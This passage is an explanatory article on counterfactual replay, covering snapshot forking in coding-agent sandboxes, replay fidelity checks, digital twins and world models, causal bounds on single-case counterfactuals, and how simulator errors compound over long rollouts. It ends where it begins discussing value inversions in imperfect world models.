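# Learned World Models and Digital Twins as Approximate Counterfactual Replay Outside Software

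## What is counterfactual replay, and why does it work in software?

Counterfactual replay means returning a system to an earlier state, changing one of an agent's actions, and running the system forward to see what would have happened. For example, a coding agent is a language model that repairs software by reading files, editing them and running tests. Suppose it edits the wrong file at step 12, continues for another twenty steps, and submits a patch that fails. If somebody saved a copy of the machine from just before step 12, the agent's supervisor can test whether a different edit would have worked, rather than judging from the log. She starts the copy, makes the other edit, lets the agent finish, and runs the tests.

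A road, a patient, a market or a company has no such copy, so people try the other action in a simulator, meaning any program that predicts how a system evolves under given actions. What they learn is only as good as the simulator. Replay in software is the standard they try to match, though it is more complicated than it looks.

### How an exact replay runs

Replay is exact when the second run takes place in the real system, restored from a snapshot of its full state. *DeltaBox* (2026), a paper on fast checkpoints for agent sandboxes (closed environments that keep an agent's commands away from the rest of the machine), divides that state into the file system and the memory of running processes. Two coding frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset the code with Git, the standard version-control tool. Git restores the files but not the running processes, so a debugging session the agent had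 open at step 12 is lost.

After the snapshot is restored, the supervisor's edit replaces the agent's, and nothing else is changed. The agent then continues under its own policy, the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes, until it submits a patch and the tests return a result. Each run, original or forked, is called a rollout. The supervisor compares the test results from the two rollouts.

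*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) defines what the sandbox must provide for the comparison to be meaningful. Let s be the state at some step, σ the snapshot operation and ρ the restore operation. The sandbox is forkable at horizon h if any fixed sequence of h actions has the same distribution of trajectories starting from ρ(σ(s)) as it has starting from s. In a deterministic sandbox, the resulting states are identical. The condition must hold for any sequence because the supervisor needs the copy to respond correctly to the edited action, which the agent did not take, as well as to the actions it did take. The horizon matters too, because a restored machine can match the original for three steps and diverge at the thirtieth, when a login expires.

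Li and colleagues used forks to train coding agents. Usually, every step in a run of up to fifty gets the same credit, based only on whether the tests pass at the end. They chose up to four steps per run, preferring those where the policy was uncertain and the action changed something. At each one, they restored the sandbox, sampled a different action, let the policy finish, and scored the original action as the original result minus the fork's result. In one run, the agent fixed a data-conversion bug at turn 12 and passed. In the fork, a sweeping rewrite at turn 12 broke a test that used to pass, so the original edit scored 1 − 0 = 1. In another run, the original edit at turn 6 put a typo in an error message and the fork's edit did not, so the original scored 0 − 1 = −1.

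After 40 hours on the same eight GPUs, a 14-billion-parameter model that learned from forks solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 GitHub issues, while one that learned from final outcomes alone solved 36.7%. A control on a smaller budget suggests that the contrast itself produced most of the gain. The model reached 36.2% with the contrast, 34.4% when the same forks were used only to swap better runs into the training data, and 33.3% with no forks. Forking took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours in the main run, however, and in a test with one training seed the advantage vanished once replay took somewhere between two and four times as much GPU time.

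This experiment used the sandbox's actual responses, without hand-labelled steps or a model trained to predict those responses. Li and colleagues describe their method as a degenerate case of model-based learning, in which the environment takes the place of the model.

A single fork is weak evidence about a step's effect. The agent keeps sampling its actions at random after the fork, so two rollouts can differ by chance, and Li and colleagues warn against reading their examples as proof that a particular edit caused a particular result. Averaged over many forks, the difference in results estimates the expected result after the original action minus the expected result after a typical alternative. To judge one particular edit, a supervisor should run it several times.

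Researchers have used replay to define which step caused a failure, but their definitions differ. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns the failure into a success when all later steps are executed again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples the step from the agent's own policy and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. If a step could have been rescued only by an edit the agent was unlikely to make, and that edit is among the proposals, *CausalFlow* counts the step as fully responsible, while resampling would give it hardly any weight.

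The changed action can also be the user's. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) test customer-service agents by saving the whole exchange before each user message, including tool state and random seed, and resuming it with a different message. With a limit of twelve runs, this found 16.2 failures per 100,000 tokens of agent output, compared with 13.6 when every run started from the beginning. The method works because the customer is also a language model and, unlike a human, doesn't remember the first conversation when the exchange is resumed.

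### Why a restored run can diverge

Counterfactual replay assumes that the restored run would have matched the original if nobody had changed anything. Replay fidelity is how closely the two match without an edit. It needs its own test because the restored run can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show that comparing replays only with one another can miss an incomplete snapshot. They took 24 mid-run states from a benchmark in which tool calls fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that it could not cause variation. They restored byte-identical snapshots of each state into five processes with the same random seed, and the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states. But the copies disagreed with the live run in 9 of the 24 states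 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the live process's position in its stream of random numbers, so the copies all started the stream from the beginning and agreed with one another even when they differed from the live run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every copy matched the live run.

The final grades never differed, because the script retried until it succeeded. Anyone who compared only pass and fail would have reported perfect fidelity.

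From this they argue that anyone who claims an agent failed because of something in its history should run the counterfactual from a state whose restoration has been measured, and publish a "replay certificate". The certificate gives the rate at which restored runs agree with an unedited reference run, judged against a threshold fixed beforehand. How strict it must be depends on the claim. A claim about what a particular run would have done requires step-by-step agreement, which is much harder to achieve when a simulator replaces the system. For a claim about averages, individual runs can differ as long as the distribution of outcomes is the same. They found no such rate reported for any of the intervention methods they reviewed, including *CausalFlow* and *Causal Agent Replay*. The proposal is new and comes from a workshop paper whose own two measurements do not apply the full standard or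 test whether this kind of divergence changes what a real language model does.

Random numbers are only one reason a replay can differ from the original run. Li and colleagues ran the known correct solution to each candidate training task three times, with different seeds and shuffled tests, and discarded every task whose results varied. This removed 6.8% of one pool and 9.4% of another. In the pool where they examined the causes, most of the discarded tasks depended on the order in which a program iterates over a set, on randomised hashes, or on an implicit time zone. They also froze the package index and replayed recorded web responses, so that updates elsewhere on the internet could not affect a fork. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a caching problem in AppWorld, a benchmark with imitation apps and databases. When they restored the old database files, the program kept using the version in memory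 and raised no error.

Services outside the sandbox are harder to restore because somebody else owns their state. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox removes the report but leaves the changes in the database. The paper's system records a compensating action for each remote change, such as writing the old row values back, and executes those actions on rollback. This works only if the service has a way to undo the change, and there is none for a message that somebody has already read.

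The language model is often an outside service as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests with the same seeds to a model hosted by a third party, and none of the four calls they could compare reproduced the original response. On a server they controlled, all 34 did. Four calls is a tiny sample, but it shows that a hosted model may not return the same response to an identical request.

The fidelity a study measures also depends on what it compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed all 71 failed runs in an old AppWorld archive, executing the recorded code unchanged. In 42 replays, the printed output, database changes and verdict all matched the original run. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised that to 68. Most of the gap came from text about when login tokens expire. When printed output was excluded from the comparison,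 66 replays matched without the resets and 70 with them. The text still matters, because a live agent reads it and may act on it.

Restored copies can also pass the full check and still diverge later. In one case, two copies matched on the output, the verdict and every database row that Liu and Lu compared. Both then gave the same reply to the same request for a password-reset code, but the request left different data in their databases. Their random number generators were in different states, which the check did not cover. A replay check therefore shows only that the copies match in what it compared, and a later action can still depend on something it left out.

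In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) use replay on a simulated robot arm to test whether acting on a failure detector's alarm works better than leaving the robot alone. They saved the state of the arm and its policy every eight or ten steps, then ran 128,340 branches from these checkpoints. In some branches the robot simply carried on. Others began with a short scripted recovery in which the arm freezes, lets go if necessary, and backs off. In 14 of one policy's 66 failures, carrying on from at least one checkpoint met the study's threshold of roughly even odds of success. The number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also an option.

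They checked fidelity before interpreting the branches. With fixed seeds, 3,000 of 3,000 replays reproduced the recorded joint movements with a maximum deviation of 0.0. But a stricter test, with the noise off and the answer known in advance, exposed a mismatch in what the policy was observing on tasks with simulated sensor noise. They corrected the code and reran the affected branches.

### Where exact replay stops

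This kind of replay does not work on a real robot arm, on a road or in a hospital ward, because nobody has the full state. A crash investigator may know the cars' positions and speeds, but not the grip of each tyre or where the driver was looking. Even a perfect record would not be enough, because no operation can return the cars to their earlier state. Each situation therefore happens once, with one action, and the outcome of the other action is never observed.

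A patient who took a drug has a recovery time with the drug and, in principle, a recovery time without it, but only the first can be observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised trial can estimate the drug's average effect by comparing groups of patients, but it cannot show how long this patient would have taken to recover without the drug. Exact replay is unusual because it lets us run both actions from the same state and observe both outcomes.

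Whether counterfactual replay is possible depends on who can restore the state, not on whether the action happens on a computer. Once a coding agent emails a customer, for example, its supervisor can no longer fully restore the earlier state.

Beyond that boundary, the system itself cannot be returned to an earlier state, so replay can only be approximate, with the other action run in a model of the system. The model may be a world model, a simulator whose dynamics are learned from data. Given a camera image of a table and a command to move a robot's gripper ten centimetres to the left, a world model might generate the video frames that would follow, even though nobody programmed the table's physics into it. Or the model may be a digital twin, a simulator of one particular real system that is kept up to date with data from that system. An airline could keep a twin of a single engine, feed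 it temperature and vibration readings from each flight, and use it to estimate the wear if the next overhaul came 200 hours late. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) uses a somewhat stricter definition, in which the twin must also inform decisions and the physical and virtual systems must influence each other. The two categories overlap, since a twin can have learned dynamics.

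*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) describes a method for testing agents in partly physical settings. In a recorded digital world, a fork starts from the frozen state. In a physical field study, it normally starts only after the researchers have built a digital representation of what they observed, and the experiment is labeled as starting from a representation. The fork's results apply to that representation, including any errors the researchers made in building it.

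A second kind of fidelity, model fidelity, is how closely a simulator's outcomes match those of the real system under the same actions. A replay check cannot measure it. The arm in *RESCUE* exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the 3,000 perfect replays show that the simulation gives the same result when repeated. They could have been just as perfect with gravity set to half its true value. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that real hardware may involve contact dynamics, damage, delays and recovery costs that their benchmark lacks, so the finding that 34 of 66 failures were recoverable applies to simulated arms. The same limit applies to simulated societies, even though a researcher can fork them as often as she likes.

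A replay check needs only the simulator and a record of its earlier run. Checking a model's fidelity to a real system requires data from that system, and there are none for an action that nobody took on the occasion being replayed. The evidence has to come from sufficiently similar occasions when somebody did take that action.

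## What must a simulator get right to say what would have happened?

A simulator can be right about what an action usually leads to but wrong about what that action would have led to on a particular occasion. Suppose a robot picks up mugs by the handle (action A) or by the rim (action B), and we have a log of its attempts. We might want to know three different things about picking up a mug by the rim.

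A prediction is about what usually follows an action. Suppose half of the rim grips in the log succeeded. A human operator chose the grips, and she chose the rim mostly when the handle was chipped or out of reach, so the rim grips were mostly on difficult mugs. An intervention is about what would follow if we imposed the action whatever the circumstances. If the robot took every mug by the rim, it might lift 70% of them. A counterfactual is about one occasion, given what happened on it. If the robot took a mug by the handle and dropped it, the counterfactual question is whether it would have kept hold of that same mug by the rim.

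The gap between 50% and 70% comes from confounding, which means that something missing from the log (here, the state of the handle) affected both the choice of action and the outcome. A world model trained on this log will tend to reproduce the 50%, unless its camera images show the handle or somebody picked the grips at random.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) describe interventional questions as forward-looking and counterfactual ones as retrospective. A hospital choosing next year's treatment protocol faces an interventional question, while a malpractice court faces a counterfactual one, because the claimant must show that the injury would not have occurred "but for" the breach in care.

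### What planning requires

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq et al., 2023) defines when a twin is "interventionally correct". Let x₀ be what we know about the system at the start, such as a patient's age and vital signs, and let a₁, …, a_T be a sequence of actions. Compare the distribution of the twin's trajectories, given x₀ and those actions, with the distribution the real system's trajectories would have if it started from x₀ and received the same actions. The twin is interventionally correct if the two distributions are equal for every action sequence and every x₀, apart from starting values that have no chance of occurring.

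"Every action sequence" includes those that nobody has tried, which is one reason we cannot certify a twin from records of past decisions without further assumptions. The condition resembles Li and colleagues' condition for a forkable sandbox, except that a sandbox fork starts from the full state, while x₀ contains only what somebody measured. An interventionally correct twin therefore gives the range of outcomes for patients whose charts match this patient's, and those patients may differ in ways the chart leaves out.

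Interventional correctness is enough for planning. A doctor choosing between two doses can run the twin ten thousand times with each and pick the dose with the better range of outcomes. Cornish and colleagues point out that this also works for policies that react to new observations. The twin doesn't need to predict the course of any particular patient's illness, which would be impossible if the illness is partly random. Cornish and colleagues consider interventional correctness the strongest guarantee that seems possible for a random process.

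Real simulators only approximate the true distribution of outcomes. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) bounds how much this error can distort a comparison between two actions. The bound uses the curve that gives the share of outcomes at or below each value. If the simulated and true curves differ by at most ε for both actions and every starting point, and all outcomes lie between a and b, then the simulated average difference between the actions is off by at most 2ε(b − a). The factor of 2 arises because each action's average can be off by up to ε(b − a), and the two errors can be in opposite directions.

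With outcomes scored from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.05, the simulated difference can be off by at most 2 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.10. If the simulator puts B ahead by 0.08, the true difference could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.18, so the comparison is undecided. If it puts B ahead by 0.15, the true lead is at least 0.05, so B is better. This limit is a worst case, and the actual error may be smaller. For example, a simulator that overrates both grips by 0.05 gets the difference between them exactly right, but nobody can count on that without checking it on both grips.

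Laudy extends the same bound to medians and other quantiles, but it doesn't hold for them. If 49% of true outcomes are 0 and 51% are 1, the median is 1. A simulator that produces 51% zeros and 49% ones has an ε of only 0.02, but its median is 0.

### Replaying a single case

For the dropped mug, an interventionally correct simulator gives a rim grasp a 70% chance of success, but that is the chance for mugs in general. The robot has already dropped this mug, which suggests that it may be wet or unusually heavy, and either would make a rim grasp less reliable too.

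The computer scientist Judea Pearl's procedure for such questions takes the evidence into account in three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances from what happened. The mug slipped, so it is more likely than the average mug to be wet.
2. Action: replace the action that was taken with the alternative, and leave everything else alone.
3. Prediction: run the model forward from the inferred circumstances.

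*"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) illustrates the steps with an example in which a sprinkler was on and the ground was slippery. Whether the ground would have been slippery with the sprinkler off depends on what else could have made it slippery, such as rain, so the first step is to update the probabilities of those other causes.

The procedure needs a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a hidden term U. For a system that changes over time, the next state is f(state, action, U). U stands for everything relevant that nobody recorded, and once U is fixed, nothing random remains. In software, restoring a snapshot replaces the first step, inferring U, because the machine's memory already contains the hidden circumstances. The random-number generator's position, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp found missing from their snapshots,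 was one of these circumstances. For a mug or a patient, we can at best infer a probability distribution over U.

Both branches must then share the same hidden factors, U. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in the 1990s) builds this into the model by giving U the same values in the real and counterfactual worlds. Otherwise the simulator tries the rim on a different mug, and the comparison mixes the effect of the grip with chance differences in U. A "twin network", which is unrelated to digital twins, is one way to compute the answer. It contains two copies of the causal model, one for what happened and one for what would have happened, linked by their hidden factors. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) explains that this helps because abduction by itself can take a lot of computation.

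The rule is easy to break by accident. Laudy considers simulated people, where a language model plays a person with given traits and responds once with a treatment and once without it. If the two responses come from separate calls, their randomness is independent. Researchers can link the outcomes by fixing the random seed or requesting both in one prompt, but Laudy warns that an imposed link is not evidence that real people's outcomes are linked in the same way.

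*CG-World* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to training data for world models, taken from computer-graphics productions. It labels a branch "strict counterfactual" only if the branch meets four criteria: it is based on a trajectory that occurred and that the engine recorded in full, the random circumstances stay the same, the alternative is actually run, and the effect on that individual case is recorded. If a branch merely starts from the same state and tries another action, the paper labels it an action intervention.

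The strict branches come from 1,000 recorded scenes in which somebody or something handles containers on a desktop. In 5,000 branches the action changes, such as the tilt angle or moment of release, and in another 5,000 the mechanism changes, such as the friction or the liquid's thickness. The records show whether the container then slipped, spilled or collided with something.

Cai and colleagues can meet the second criterion because a graphics engine, unlike a camera pointed at a real table, stores everything that affects a spill. They acknowledge that their records are not equivalent to real physics.

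### How much one case leaves open

Even if we know exactly how often each grip succeeds, we may not know whether gripping the rim would have held this mug. Suppose gripping the handle succeeds on 60% of mugs and gripping the rim succeeds on 70%, and let q be the share of mugs that slip when gripped by the handle but would hold if gripped by the rim.

The rim holds 70% of mugs and the handle holds 60%, so q, the share that only the rim would hold, is at least 70 − 60 = 10%. It is at most 40%, because the handle fails on only 40% of mugs. We know that the handle failed on this mug, so we divide by 40%. The chance that the rim would have held it is between 10/40 = 25% and 40/40 = 100%.

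The table shows both extremes and a case in between, for 100 mugs.

| | Failures overlap as much as possible | Failures are unrelated | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both grips hold | 60 | 42 | 30 |
| Only the handle holds | 0 | 18 | 30 |
| Only the rim holds | 10 | 28 | 40 |
| Both grips fail | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Chance that the rim would have held, given that the handle failed | 25% | 70% | 100% |

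In every column the handle holds 60 mugs and the rim holds 70, so we can't tell the columns apart however many trials we run with one grip per mug. The first column would be right if mugs slip because they are wet, which makes both grips worse. The last would be right if every mug that is hard to hold by the handle is easy to hold by the rim. We get the middle column if we ignore the rule about shared randomness and draw fresh random numbers for the second branch. The rim grip's chance of holding is then 70% whether or not the handle grip held, which is the answer to the interventional question.

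Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), call this quantity the probability of sufficiency. The malpractice court wants the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl derive bounds for both probabilities instead of single values. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates their result and notes that the bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value in the range, some causal model that fits the data gives that value. If A and B have success rates p_A and p_B, the probability that B would have succeeded where A failed lies between max(0, (p_B − p_A)/(1 − p_A)) and min(1, p_B/(1 − p_A)).

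The range is much narrower when the actions have very different effects. In Balke and Pearl's example, Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann goes to and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Both missed a particular party, and we want the probability that Bob would have gone if Ann had. If he skips her parties only when he is ill or busy, the probability is 90%. If he skips them only when he is angry with her and does the opposite of whatever she does, it is 100%, because an angry Bob would have gone to the party she missed, so he can't have been angry. The formula gives a range of 89% to 100%, so the choice of explanation hardly matters here.

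According to Laudy, any simulator that compares two actions contains an outcome distribution for each action and a link (called a copula in statistics) between the two outcomes in the same case. Researchers can test the distributions by taking one action in some cases and the other action in others, but they cannot test the link this way because no case shows both outcomes. Most of Laudy's validation scheme consists of tests of the distributions.

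In his example, two simulators model a treatment that raises the average outcome from 5 to 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. In one simulator, people who do well with the treatment would mostly have done well without it (a correlation of 0.9), and 87% of people benefit. In the other, the correlation is −0.5, so 61% benefit and 39% are worse off. Both simulators match every observable outcome. A health service that cares only about the average could use either, but a patient who wants to know whether the treatment is likely to harm her would get very different answers from them.

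Laudy puts the possible share of people who benefit at 60% to 100%, but this range considers only perfect agreement and perfect reversal between the two outcomes. The share could be below 60%, because the same two distributions also fit a treatment that does nothing for 80% of people and raises the outcome of the other 20% by about 5 points on average.

We also rarely know the success rates exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives bounds that also allow for this. Suppose we know each grip's success rate only to within five points. The handle may then fail on as few as 35% of mugs, and the rim may hold as few as 65%. The paper's formula for cases where no further assumption applies then gives a lower limit of (0.65 − (1 − 0.35))/0.35 = 0. The single-case range is now 0% to 100%, so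 we can conclude nothing definite about the rim from the drop.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

To get a narrower answer, we have to make an assumption about the mechanism. The simplest is monotonicity, which means that the action with the better average never does worse in any single case. If the rim would hold every mug that the handle would hold, the first column of the table applies and the answer is 25%. In this example, the assumption that favours the rim most also gives the lowest chance that the rim would have saved the mug.

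Monotonicity works when the only outcomes are success and failure, but patients can end up in many states. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes. Their probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the original action, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. We take the original action and observe outcome 2. One way to model the randomness is to lay the outcomes end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and pick a random point. If they lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, every point that gives outcome 2 under the original action gives outcome 3 under the alternative. If we swap the last two, it gives outcome 4 instead. Both orders reproduce all the probabilities, so we cannot use data to choose between them. The first is odd, however, because the alternative made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before.

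Their Gumbel-max model rules out such cases. It scores each possible outcome by adding a random number to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. To replay a case, we draw random numbers consistent with what happened, then recompute the scores using the same numbers and the other action's probabilities. The result can change to another outcome only if that outcome's probability has risen relative to the observed one's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. With two outcomes it implies monotonicity, so the model also gives 25% for the mug.

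Researchers tested Gumbel-max replay on a sepsis simulator. They generated 1,000 patient records under a good treatment policy, hid blood glucose and diabetes status, and learned both a model and a new treatment policy from the remaining data. Two standard methods and the Gumbel-max replays all rated the new policy better than the old one. But the new policy did worse when run in the original simulator, which shows that a counterfactual method cannot make up for a model that gets the effects of interventions wrong.

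The replays helped to find the mistake because they were about individual patients. In about 10% of the records, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have saved them. In the case Oberst and Sontag examine, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had learned that patients usually went home if treatment stopped when their other vital signs were normal. A doctor with the full chart could spot this mistake without trusting the replay's prediction.

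Later work has relied more heavily on the Gumbel-max model. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), for example, considers only Gumbel-max models, because without that restriction the probabilities do not determine a single answer. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) objects that Gumbel-max is only one of many causal models that fit the same process. Oberst and Sontag had themselves conceded that data alone cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that reproduces the same probabilities.

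Lally and colleagues measured how much the choice of causal model can matter. They used records of a weak policy to compute which actions to change, once with a Gumbel-max model and once with bounds that cover many causal models. They then scored each plan by its average reward under the least favourable model. In Frozen Lake, a small game in which an agent crosses ice, the plans based on bounds scored 34.6 and the Gumbel-max plans scored −4.8. The test favours the plans based on bounds, which were designed for the worst case. Still, it shows that a plan can look good under one model and do badly under another that fits the data equally well.

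In their experiments, more data also narrowed the bounds on counterfactual outcomes but did not eliminate the gap between them. In a small grid world, they bounded the reward a better policy would have earned in runs of a weaker one. With 10,000 recorded runs to learn from, the lower and upper bounds averaged 183 and 398. With a million runs, they averaged 241 and 389. With the true transition probabilities, which amounts to unlimited data, they were still 249 and 387.

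These bounds also depend on assumptions. Lally and colleagues keep counterfactual stability and add a monotonicity condition, because without such assumptions the bounds are often close to 0% and 100% at each step, and the uncertainty builds up over a run. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also narrows the range, using partial knowledge of which variables affect which others.

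We can sometimes get indirect evidence about the link. Laudy proposes checking a simulator's assumed correlation against crossover trials, in which each patient gets one treatment for a period and then the other. Similarly, a robot could try each mug by the handle and then by the rim. If the mugs that slip from one grip usually slip from the other, the first column of the table is closer to the truth. How much we learn depends on how well the circumstances repeat. A wet mug is probably still wet a minute later, but a patient cured by the first treatment cannot show what the second would have done.

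## How does a small model error become a wrong verdict?

Laudy's bound on a comparison between two actions starts from ε, the error in a simulator's final outcomes. Developers of a world model usually measure how well it predicts the next step instead. A replay may take hundreds of steps, and each one starts from the state the model predicted in the step before.

Such a rollout has two sources of error. Measurements of the starting state are incomplete, since a camera can show where a mug stands but not how much coffee is in it. Each predicted step is also slightly off, perhaps because the model uses a slightly wrong value for the table's friction.

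### How errors accumulate

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a rollout never recovers from an error. About 90% of rollouts are still correct after 10 steps, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100, and less than 1% after 500.

A random system has no single correct next state, so we compare probabilities. The model's error is the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states (its total variation distance from reality). If a mug really slips 3% of the time and the model gives 4%, the error is 0.01. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that if the error is at most δ for every state and action, the real and simulated distributions after t steps overlap by at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, that minimum is again about 37%.

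The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, turns this drift into an error in a policy's value. Value here means the total reward we expect from the policy, with at most 1 unit of reward per step and each step counting γ times as much as the one before. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon h = 1/(1 − γ) of 100 steps and a maximum value of 100. If the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R and its next-state probabilities by at most δ, then for every policy

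|real value − simulated value| ≤ ε_R·h + γ·δ·h².

The first term grows in proportion to the horizon, because a wrong reward adds at most ε_R of error at each step. The second grows with the square of the horizon, because the rollout can go wrong at about h steps and each time can lose up to h steps' worth of later reward. For this reason, *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats errors in the reward as the milder problem.

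With δ = 0.01, h = 100 and perfect rewards, the lemma allows an error of 99 on a scale from 0 to 100. With δ = 0.02 it allows 198, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the usual proof, in which the model can misplace another δ of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They count only the probability that is still in the right place, and with perfect rewards their limit is

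h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

The bound is 50 for δ = 0.01 and 66 for δ = 0.02. No tighter bound is possible without more assumptions, because a constructed example reaches this one exactly. In this example, the real system has a state that gives a reward of 1 unit per step forever. In the model, each step has a small chance of moving to a state with no reward and no exit.

Many real systems can recover from small errors. A marble dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom even if the simulator starts it a centimetre to the left. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers such cases by measuring the distance between the real and simulated states instead of counting each simulated state as right or wrong. If each step multiplies the existing error by at most K and adds a new error of at most Δ, the total error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). Suppose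 Δ is one millimetre. If K is 0.9, the error never exceeds one centimetre, however long the rollout. If K is 1, the error can reach 10 centimetres after 100 steps. If K is 1.1, the bound after 100 steps is about 138 metres, and it stops being useful long before then.

*SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark of world models in simple simulated environments, found that a model called MoSim had low error over short rollouts, but that its error grew exponentially over longer ones. It also found that error fell with time in a task where an object spins and comes to rest, probably because an object at rest is easy to predict.

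Developers can slow the growth of model error in several ways, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of them eliminates it. They can correct the rollout at intervals with fresh observations. This works for a robot that looks at the table again after each movement, but a counterfactual rollout has none to use, because the other action never happened. Developers can also keep simulated rollouts short and start each from a recorded state, a method described in the survey *World Models* (2026). That helps only if the outcome in question comes soon after the changed action.

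### When the starting state is slightly wrong

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially, so a small measurement error ruins a long forecast even if the simulator's laws are exactly right. Weather is the standard example. According to *HealDA* (2026), a paper on estimating the current state of the atmosphere, forecast error roughly doubles each day. At that rate, halving the error in the starting state adds one day to the forecast, and cutting it to a tenth adds a little over three.

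*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested this by comparing runs of the European weather centre's 9-kilometre model that followed the same laws from different starting states. When the starting states differed by as much as the uncertainty in today's measurements, the runs became as different as they could get after 10 to 12 days. When the differences were a tenth as large, this took 14 to 15 days.

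One run with these smaller differences began on 24 December 2015. Fifteen days later it simulated extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe. In reality, northern Europe had a severe cold spell, and temperatures in most of the United States were near normal.

Better measurements also bring diminishing returns, because the smallest errors grow fastest, starting in areas of rain and spreading to whole weather systems. Zhang and colleagues estimate from their fitted curve that reducing the starting error much further might add only hours or minutes to the forecast range.

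Chaos is therefore a much bigger problem for a counterfactual about one occasion than for a question about averages. No simulator could determine whether a particular storm would have struck a city three weeks after some small change, but one could still give the right frequency of storms, which is all that interventional correctness requires.

A learned weather model may understate how fast small errors grow. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such models forecast well but lack the rapid growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but not how those motions amplify errors.

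One test used four published versions of Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model, without retraining them. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and small differences between its runs grew slowly. In the version that advances one hour at a time, small differences grew almost as fast as in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

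Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model can replay a counterfactual. The two branches of a replay often start with only a small difference, and if small differences grow too slowly in the model, it will tend to underestimate the possible effects of the changed action. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution, however, that a learned model is not wrong merely because it differs from a physics-based one.

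An error in the starting state is also hard to distinguish from an error in the model. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, took ten-day forecasts from GraphCast, another learned weather model, and corrected them using the weather that followed. Adjusting only the starting state cut the forecast error by 79%, adjusting only the model cut it by 76%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. These reductions are too similar to show whether the starting state or the model was wrong.

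They then gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, where the error fell by only 14%. Much of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's flaws. When they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both models, the gain from the starting state alone was 31% in GraphCast and 21% in Pangu-Weather. This still does not prove that the new starting states are closer to the truth, because the two models may share errors.

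The same doubt applies to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), which reported skilful forecasts of past weather to at least 33 days from adjusted starting states, far beyond the usual limit of two weeks. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure such results show that the limit is longer, since part of the fit may be overfitting.

A small model error can distort abduction, the step of a counterfactual in which we infer hidden circumstances from what happened. Suppose a robot pushes a mug, the mug slides to a stop, and the model has too little friction. The model can still match the recorded stopping point exactly if we infer that the mug was moving more slowly than it was. But whether the mug would have tipped over if the robot had left a book in its path depends on its speed, so the model may wrongly predict that it would have stayed upright.

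### Why almost every imperfect model has a value inversion

An error in value changes a decision only if it changes which option ranks highest. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) studies when this can happen. A policy π has value J(π) in reality and Ĵ(π) in the model. A value inversion is a pair of policies, π and π′, for which J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′). The paper calls a model "exploitable" if at least one such pair exists, even if no agent ever finds it.

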